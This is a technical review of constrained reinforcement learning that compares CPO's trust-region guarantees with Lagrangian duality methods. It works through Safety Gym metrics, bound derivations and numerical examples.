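# Lagrangian and trust-region algorithms for constrained policy optimization compared

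## The constrained learning problem and how success is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's control program, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called cost, which measures something the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, speeding or wear on a joint. The agent must then maximise reward while keeping expected cost at or below a chosen limit. Two families of algorithms are commonly used for this. Trust-region methods restrict each update to the agent's behaviour to keep cost near or below the limit. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training.

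*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained algorithms. In one task, a robot must drive to a goal, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular hazard areas are scattered over the floor; *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a version with eight. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step inside a hazard area has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. If the average cost per episode is limited to 25, the robot may spend an average of at most 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazard areas.

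Reward and cost conflict here because the shortest way to a goal often crosses a hazard. In *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with a similar task, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted one episode from each of two trained robots. The robot trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the one trained with a cost limit went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

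Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each hazard step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to "at most 25 steps". The robot will be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A fixed penalty also doesn't address safety while the robot is still learning.

### Policies, returns and the cost limit

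A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In the work covered here, it is a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training alternates between running the current policy to gather a batch of data and updating the weights. The policy after update $k$ is called the iterate $\pi_k$.

The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

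$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the future fades. At $\gamma=0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set it out for one or more costs, is then the problem

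$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

Theoretical and experimental papers measure $J_C$ on different scales. Proofs mostly use the discounted sum, but the figure of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues, who count undiscounted cost per episode. A robot that incurs 0.025 cost per step reaches 25 over 1,000 steps, but only about 2.5 when discounted at $\gamma=0.99$. Some papers also multiply every value by $(1-\gamma)$, which converts the 2.5 back to a per-step cost of 0.025.

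The limit applies to average cost, so it does not guarantee that every episode stays within $d$, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A robot that spends no steps in hazards in nine of ten episodes and 250 in the tenth has an expected cost of 25 and is feasible. For tasks where any violation is unacceptable, *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a stricter measure, the share of episodes with no cost. That share is 90% for this robot and zero for one that spends 20 steps in hazards every episode, although the second robot has a lower expected cost. Which robot is safer depends on the application and cannot be determined from the CMDP alone.

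Algorithms also need a way to determine which actions to make more likely. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the policy's average expected return from that state. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the same difference for cost. Steering across a hazard towards a nearby goal typically has a positive advantage for both return and cost, so a constrained algorithm has to trade the higher return against the higher cost.

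### How TRPO and PPO change a policy

Most of the constrained algorithms build on two unconstrained ones, TRPO and PPO. Both start from the policy gradient, the direction in weight space that raises expected return fastest. Its usual estimate from a batch is

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage: actions that turned out better than average become more probable, the rest less so. The formula gives a direction but no safe distance. The data come from the old policy, and a policy that moves far from it will visit states the batch hardly covers.

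Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with the distance explicitly. They estimate the gain from a new policy with a surrogate, which reweights the old data by how much more or less likely the new policy makes each action:

$$L_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\,A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\Big].$$

The surrogate keeps the old policy's distribution of states. Up to a constant factor it matches the true change in return for very small steps, and it can go wrong for larger ones. TRPO therefore maximizes $L_k(\pi)$ only over policies close to the current one:

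$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi L_k(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In one state it equals $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}$, and the bar denotes an average over the states the old policy visited. If a policy chooses between two actions evenly and an update shifts the odds to 60:40, the divergence in that state is about 0.02; a shift to 90:10 gives about 0.37. The set of policies within $\delta$ is the trust region, and $\delta$ is its radius. (Papers differ on which policy comes first in the divergence; for small steps the two orders nearly agree.)

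The TRPO step departs from the theory behind it. The original proof of steady improvement uses an objective with a penalty proportional to the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state. With the coefficient from the proof, the steps would be very small, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard bound. They then bounded the average divergence instead of the largest, because a separate bound for every state is impractical. As a result, a policy can change a great deal in a rarely visited state and still lie inside the trust region.

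PPO drops the explicit region. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write $\rho_t(\theta)$, in effect, for the ratio of new to old action probability (their own letter is $r_t$) and maximize

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. This needs gradients alone, where TRPO also uses the curvature of the KL divergence. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82; the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than random. Clipping discourages large changes but puts no hard cap on the KL divergence, which matters for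 any guarantee that needs such a cap.

### Two ways to enforce the limit

TRPO and PPO ignore cost, so constrained methods add it either as a constraint on the update or as a term in the objective. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), the main trust-region method, takes the first approach. Like TRPO, it keeps each new policy close to the old one, but it also requires the new policy's estimated cost to stay within the limit $d$. Lagrangian methods keep the original update but maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost instead of reward alone. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while measured cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below, so an unsafe policy may persist for many updates before $\lambda$ is large enough to correct it. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are PPO and TRPO with this altered objective. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps TRPO's trust region, which limits how far the policy moves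 but not its cost.

### What to measure

Comparisons often conflate whether the final policy obeys the limit, how much unsafe behaviour occurred during training, and how much reward the policy earns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, formally separate the first two. They define one problem as finding the best feasible policy, and another as achieving a high return at iterate $k$ while keeping every iterate up to $k$ feasible. Solving the first may be enough for a robot that learns in simulation before deployment, but a robot that learns on a factory floor faces the second.

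Final violation is how far the cost of the last iterate $\pi_K$ exceeds the limit, $\max(0,\,J_C(\pi_K)-d)$. Current benchmarks mostly report this or something close to it. For example, Tomilin and colleagues run the final policy for 128 episodes and call it safe if its average cost is below 25. Ray and colleagues divide the violation by that of an unconstrained PPO agent, so a score of 1 means the policy exceeds the limit by as much as an agent that ignores cost.

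Reward means little without that check, since an agent can always get more reward by incurring more cost. Ray and colleagues suggest ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. This rule is clear but harsh at the boundary, because a robot that sits still in a safe spot for 1,000 steps would rank above one that reaches 30 goals at a cost of 26. It is therefore better to read the reward and cost columns together than to rely on a single ranking.

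Two measures cover the training period. The cost rate is total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of environment steps. For episodes of 1,000 steps and $d=25$, a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. Cost regret, in the form that Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use, adds up only the excess over the limit. For a single cost it is

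$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step, including those within the allowance, and because it makes runs of different lengths comparable. They concede that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

Two hypothetical runs illustrate the weakness. Each run has 100 policies, and each policy gathers 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, for a total of 3 million steps per run. In the steady run, every policy has an expected cost of exactly 25. In the swinging run, the expected cost alternates every ten policies between 45 and 5, starting at 45.

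| Measure | Steady run | Swinging run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Final violation | 0 | 0 |
| Cost regret | 0 | 1,000 |
| Share of policies over the limit | 0% | 50% |

The runs have the same cost rate and final violation, yet half the policies in the oscillating run spent nearly twice the permitted time in hazard areas. That run also ended without a violation only because of when training stopped. If training had stopped ten updates earlier, the last policy would have had a cost of 45 and the final violation would have been 20.

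Cost regret has the opposite weakness because it does not distinguish between runs that stay within the limit. A run that held steady at 5 would score zero, the same as the run that held steady at 25, despite having a fifth as many hazard steps. The cost rate is the better guide if each unsafe step does the same harm whenever it happens, while cost regret is better if the limit marks a level that no policy should exceed.

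Without the positive part in the formula, $\max(0,\cdot)$, the swinging run would also score zero, because the 50 policies at 20 under the limit would offset the 50 at 20 over it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have zero regret in this weaker sense while being unsafe every second episode. They note that overcautious driving in one episode does not make up for a crash in the episode before.

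Real training runs also show that a method can exceed the cost limit during training and still finish within it. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods on a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training.

Papers measure constraint violations differently, so their numbers need conversion before they can be compared. Cost regret grows with the number of updates, so an algorithm that updates twice as often on the same data can have twice the regret for the same behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues avoid this by averaging the excess cost across training and dividing by $d$, which gives 0.4 for the swinging run. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs over the limit but leaves out the first 30% of training, when violations may be most common. The swinging run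 would then score 43% instead of 50%. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts individual episodes that exceed the limit, so even a feasible policy can score badly if its cost varies between episodes.

Sampling noise also distorts cost regret, because experimenters estimate $J_C(\pi_k)$ from a finite number of episodes. If a policy's true expected cost is exactly at the limit of 25, roughly half the estimates will exceed it. Cost regret adds up those overshoots and discards the undershoots, so it is positive even though no policy broke the limit. The cost rate does not have this bias, because high and low episodes average out.

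## What the theory of Constrained Policy Optimization guarantees

CPO has to choose a new policy before anyone has run it. All its data come from the current policy, so it must predict what a slightly different policy would cost. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how wrong that prediction can be. If the predicted cost of the new policy is at most $d$, and its average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$, then its true cost satisfies

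$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term is the allowed excess over the limit. It depends on $\varepsilon_C$, the largest increase or decrease in cost, in any state, from switching to the new policy's actions.

An invented example makes the proof easier to follow. A robot starts in an empty hall next to a cluttered room, which it cannot leave once inside. Each step in which it hits something has a cost of 1. Under the current policy, the robot enters the room with probability 0.0005 at each step in the hall, and hits something with probability 0.1 at each step in the room. A candidate policy raises these probabilities to 0.003 and 0.3. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expected discounted cost is 0.47 for the current policy and 6.87 for the candidate. The average KL divergence between them is just under 0.01, the trust-region radius that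 Achiam and colleagues used in all their experiments, so the candidate lies inside the trust region.

### From the old policy's data to the new policy's cost

The proof starts from an exact identity, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let $\mu_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. For any two policies,

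$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

To see why, let $V(s)$ be the old policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. The cost advantage of an action is then the average of $c+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ over the next state $s'$. If we add these terms along a path that the new policy takes, discounting the term at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, all the $V$ terms cancel except $-V(s_0)$. The sum is therefore the path's discounted cost minus $V(s_0)$, and its average over paths is the new policy's expected discounted cost minus the old policy's.

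The identity is no use for choosing a policy, because $\mu_{\pi'}$ describes the states that the new policy would visit. CPO replaces it with $\mu_\pi$, for which it has data:

$$\text{predicted cost}=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

This is the surrogate for cost. In the example, it predicts a cost of 3.66, but the actual cost is 6.87. The prediction includes the extra visits to the room at the old collision rate, and the extra collisions at the old frequency of visits, but it leaves out the extra collisions during the extra visits. If the limit were 3.7, the candidate would pass both of CPO's tests even though its actual cost is nearly twice the limit.

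The error of the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(\mu_{\pi'}(s)-\mu_\pi(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Achiam and colleagues bound it by treating every state as if it were the worst one. That is where $\varepsilon_C$ comes in:

$$\varepsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

The quantity $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all starting states, when the new policy chooses the robot's first action and the old policy chooses the rest. In the example it is 0.2, because the new policy hits something in the room with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The error is at most $\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total difference between $\mu_{\pi'}$ and $\mu_\pi$.

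The next step bounds that difference by how much the policy itself has changed. The measure is total variation, $D_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)|$, the amount of probability that the update moves from some actions to others. It is 0.1 when the odds in a state go from 50:50 to 60:40. Achiam and colleagues show that

$$\sum_s|\mu_{\pi'}(s)-\mu_\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\big].$$

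The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the case in which a single different action permanently changes the robot's path. Multiplying it by the $1/(1-\gamma)$ already in the identity gives the $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the final bound.

Trust-region methods limit KL divergence, so the last step converts total variation to KL. Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$ in each state. For the shift from 50:50 to 60:40 it is almost exact, with 0.1003 on the right against 0.1 on the left. Jensen's inequality then allows the average to move inside the square root, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The average total variation is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and substituting this gives the allowed excess at the top of the section. (Milosevic and colleagues later pointed out that any divergence at least as large as the average KL can take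 its place.)

Each step makes the bound looser. For the hall and the room, the figures are:

| Stage of the proof | Error in predicted cost |
|---|---|
| True error | 3.2 |
| Bound after treating every state as the worst | 7.3 |
| Bound after the step to average total variation | 47 |
| Bound after the step to average KL | 280 |

Converting to KL makes the bound six times looser here. Pinsker's inequality contributes a factor of about 4.2, mainly because the update makes a very rare action in the hall six times as likely. The total variation there is 0.0025, while the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.038. Jensen's inequality contributes another factor of about 1.4 because the policy changes much more in the room than in the hall. Jensen's inequality would be exact if the policy changed by the same amount everywhere.

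Achiam and colleagues' bound still improves on the earlier one that Schulman and colleagues proved in the TRPO paper. The earlier bound uses the square of the largest total variation in any state and the largest advantage of any single action, and it gives about 15,000 for the same example. Achiam and colleagues' bound uses the average divergence, so unlike the earlier one it covers the trust region that TRPO and CPO actually impose.

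### When the guarantee applies

The result applies to a single update. It assumes that CPO uses the exact expected advantages and solves its optimization problem exactly. It also assumes that the problem has a solution, meaning that some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit.

Under these conditions the excess does not build up over training. Every update starts from the current policy's actual cost and aims for $d$ again, so the bound after the hundredth update has the same form as after the first. The matching result for reward is weaker in this respect:

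$$J_R(\pi_{k+1})\ge J_R(\pi_k)-\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon_C$ for reward. This permits a fall at every update, and the falls could add up. Its proof compares the new policy with the option of leaving the policy unchanged. CPO has that option only while the current policy is feasible, so an update that starts over the limit has no such floor under its reward.

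A designer also cannot calculate the allowed excess from $\delta$ alone, because $\varepsilon_C$ depends on the new policy and on the worst state, which the batch may not contain. The trust region doesn't limit how much the policy changes in that state either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the largest divergence can stay high however small the average becomes.

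### How large the allowed excess is

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99}{0.01^2}\,\varepsilon_C\approx 1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C.$$

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 2.5. The bound is therefore useful to a designer only if $\varepsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. Above that, the budget plus the excess allowed by the bound is more than 100, the cost of a robot that spends every step in a hazard.

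$\varepsilon_C$ can easily exceed 0.07. Suppose a robot at the edge of a hazard crosses it with probability 0.1, and crossing adds 10 to its expected discounted cost compared with turning away. An update that raises the probability to 0.2 makes $\varepsilon_C$ at least 1, so the allowed excess is at least 1,400.

Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess only with the square root of $\delta$. With $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, keeping the excess under 1 requires $\delta$ near $5\times10^{-7}$, about 20,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01, which would make steps about 140 times shorter. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because $\varepsilon_C$ would also shrink as the two policies got closer. If it shrank in proportion to the step, $\delta$ near $7\times10^{-5}$ would be enough, which is still about 140 times smaller than CPO's setting.

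The discount factor matters more than anything else in the formula. The table keeps $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Highest possible discounted cost | Budget for 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 | Allowed excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5 | 140 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5 | 563 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 25 | 14,100 |

At 0.9 the bound does rule something out, though the excess is five times the budget. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments at 0.995.

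Part of the bound's growth is only a change of scale, since a discounted sum gets larger as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that the bound still diverges after multiplication by $(1-\gamma)$, which converts it to a per-step scale. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, note that TRPO and related algorithms nevertheless work best at discount factors close to 1, where the theory is least informative.

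Dai and Gluzman trace the problem to the assumption that a different action can change the robot's path permanently. In many tasks the effect fades, as when a robot swerves around a box and is soon back where it would have been anyway. They replace one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ with an ergodicity coefficient, which is small when the starting state soon stops affecting where the system ends up. If the coefficient were 10, the allowed excess at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$ would fall from 140 to 14, which is still more than five times the budget. The coefficient is also hard to know in advance because it depends on how the environment behaves under the new policy, and one of their estimates for it grows with the number of states. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) derives a similar bound for problems that limit the long-run average cost, with a constant that covers the slowest-mixing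 policy.

The difficulty remains without discounting, as recent work on training language models shows. In that setting, each step produces one token (a word or piece of a word), and $\gamma$ is 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound in which the error grows with $T(T-1)$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens, so the sequence length plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that, under a bound of this kind, the error could be as large as 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a worst-case KL divergence of only 0.0001 per token, when the highest possible reward is 1. Their own best bound reduces this to 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything at those settings.

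Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that in the limiting case $\gamma=1$, the trust region that TRPO's theory justifies contains only the old policy. They conclude that the radius should be tuned rather than derived from the theory. CPO already treats its radius, $\delta$, as a setting to tune.

The loose bound doesn't show that CPO exceeds its limit by large amounts. It is calculated for the worst environment consistent with a few numbers, and in the hall and the room the true error was 3.2, while the bound was 280. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit. A bound above the highest possible cost can't explain that result, because it would hold however high the cost was.

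### The update with a full guarantee

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that never exceeds the limit. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing it with $d$, and subtracts a similar penalty from the reward objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)}\le d.$$

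If the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large enough and the first policy is feasible, every later policy is also feasible and reward never falls. The update problem at each step always has a solution, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the constraint.

The guarantee requires very small updates, which slow learning. In the theory, $\beta=\sqrt2\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 1,400 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$. If a policy has a cost of 2.0 under a limit of 2.5, and an update has no predicted effect on cost, the remaining 0.5 allows a KL divergence of at most $(0.5/1400)^2$, or about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. The update may also stall. For short steps, the predicted gain in reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of the step, so if the penalty grows faster, the best choice is to leave the policy unchanged, which keeps it within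 its limit but stops learning.

CPO drops both penalties and caps the divergence instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{predicted cost}\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

This permits useful steps, but the updated policy is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints and may exceed their limits by up to the amount worked out above. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore classes trust-region updates of this type as approximate policy improvement.

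### How CPO computes its step

Solving even this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO solves a simpler one. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ the gradient of predicted cost, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the amount by which the current policy is over the limit (negative if it is under). CPO treats reward and cost as linear in $x$. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x=0$, so the first term that matters is quadratic, with a curvature matrix $H$:

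$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\quad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

The problem has thousands of unknowns but only two constraints. Its dual, an equivalent problem whose unknowns are prices on the constraints, therefore has only two: $\lambda$ for cost and $\eta$ for KL divergence. (Achiam and colleagues call them $\nu$ and $\lambda$.) Once CPO has the prices, the step is

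$$x=\frac1\eta\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

This is the direction TRPO would take if it maximized reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian can therefore take the same step when their multipliers are equal. However, CPO computes $\lambda$ from scratch at every update, using the current gradients and constraint violation.

With a single cost, the prices have a closed form. Let $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$. If the ordinary TRPO step already keeps predicted cost within the limit, $\lambda$ is zero. If both constraints bind,

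$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r+\eta c}{s}.$$

The multiplier is larger when changes to the weights that raise reward also raise cost, which makes $r$ large, and when the policy is further over the limit. $c^2/s$ measures how far the policy must move to get back to the limit. If $c$ is positive and $c^2/s$ exceeds $2\delta$, the policy can't reach the limit in one step, so the problem has no solution. (The appendix of the CPO paper has $\delta$ in place of $2\delta$ because its version of the problem omits the factor ½.)

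A numerical example with two weights illustrates this. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta=0.005$, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. With $g=(3,4)$ and $b=(5,0)$, raising the first weight increases both reward and cost, while raising the second increases only reward.

| Cost minus limit before the step | $\lambda$ | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
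| −0.4 | 0 | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 | (0, 0.1) | +0.40 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 1.2 | (−0.06, 0.08) | +0.14 | −0.3 |
| +0.6 | none (recovery step) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.30 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the policy is far enough below the limit that CPO takes the TRPO step. When the policy is at the limit, CPO leaves the first weight unchanged. When the policy is 0.3 over the limit, CPO lowers that weight just enough to return to the limit and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. In the last row, the policy is 0.6 over the limit, and no step of length 0.1 can remove that excess.

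For that situation Achiam and colleagues added the recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

"Constrained Policy Optimization" uses this direction for recovery because the ordinary CPO step approaches it as the set of acceptable steps shrinks to a point. The bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit doesn't cover a recovery step, since it applies only when the predicted cost is within the limit. In the last row, the predicted cost is still 0.1 over the limit after the update.

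The formulas require $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, but $H$ is too big to invert. The simulated humanoid in the 2017 experiments had a policy network with about 9,000 weights, so its $H$ would have about 81 million entries. CPO instead approximates $H^{-1}g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies $H$ by a series of vectors without storing $H$. TRPO does this once per update, and CPO does it a second time to approximate $H^{-1}b$ for the cost constraint.

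The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong over the full step, so CPO runs a backtracking line search, which tests the proposed step against the batch and shortens it until the estimated cost and KL divergence are acceptable. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the search tries up to 15 steps by default, each 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the last is about 4% of the original length.

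The line search corrects errors in the approximations, but it uses the same surrogate and batch as the rest of the update, so it can't detect a change in which states the policy visits. In the hall-and-room example, with a limit of 3.7, it would accept the full step because the surrogate cost is 3.66 and the KL divergence is within 0.01. The batch also gives only noisy estimates of $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$. The resulting policy is therefore not the exact solution that the theorem describes, and the allowed excess is not a proven limit on its cost.

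Achiam and colleagues acknowledged the gap and proposed a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. CPO constrains a larger cost, $C^+=C+\Delta$, in place of the original cost $C$, where $\Delta$ is never negative. If the policy keeps $C^+$ within the limit, it keeps $C$ within it too, usually by some margin. In their experiments, $\Delta$ was the estimated probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, which a small neural network learned to predict during training. The extra term also penalizes the robot before it reaches a hazard, whereas the original cost stays at zero until the robot is inside.

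The margin is a practical addition with no fixed relation to the bound. Achiam and colleagues gave $\Delta$ a weight of 1 in three of their five tasks and 0.01 in a fourth, and left it out of the fifth because its episodes were short. The protection it provides depends on how well the network predicts danger, and a poor predictor can make the robot too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) keeps the bound and the margin unchanged, but reports that later tests in Safety Gym revealed "the limits of CPO" and turned the research towards Lagrangian methods.

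## What duality theory guarantees for Lagrangian methods

CPO's theory bounds the damage from a single update. Lagrangian methods come with no bound of that kind, and the theory behind them describes where training should end up. It starts from the Lagrangian, which combines return and cost in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The constrained problem is the same as $\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}L(\pi,\lambda)$. If a policy is over the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound, so that policy cannot be the maximizer. If a policy is within the limit, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda=0$, where it equals the policy's return.

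Lagrangian methods reverse the order and solve $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r-\lambda c$, so any standard algorithm can be used. Its optimal value, $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, is the dual function. $D$ is convex in $\lambda$ however complicated the policies are, because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines. $D$ is never below the best feasible return, but its minimum, which is the value of the reversed problem, may be above it. The difference is the duality gap.

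### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route has a return of 30 and a cost of 50, and the long route has a return of 20 and a cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 25. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $20+10p$ and its expected cost is $50p$. The best feasible policy therefore takes each route with probability $1/2$, which gives an expected return of 25 and an expected cost of 25.

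For this robot, $D(\lambda)=25\lambda+\max(30-50\lambda,\;20)$. It equals 27.5 at $\lambda=0.1$, 25 at $\lambda=0.2$ and 27.5 at $\lambda=0.3$. The minimum, 25, equals the best feasible return, so there is no duality gap.

The optimal multiplier, 0.2, is the return gained per unit increase in the cost limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 would let the robot take the short route slightly more often and increase its return by 0.2. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the multiplier as the slope of the curve that gives the best return for each level of cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly tighter limit greatly reduces the return.

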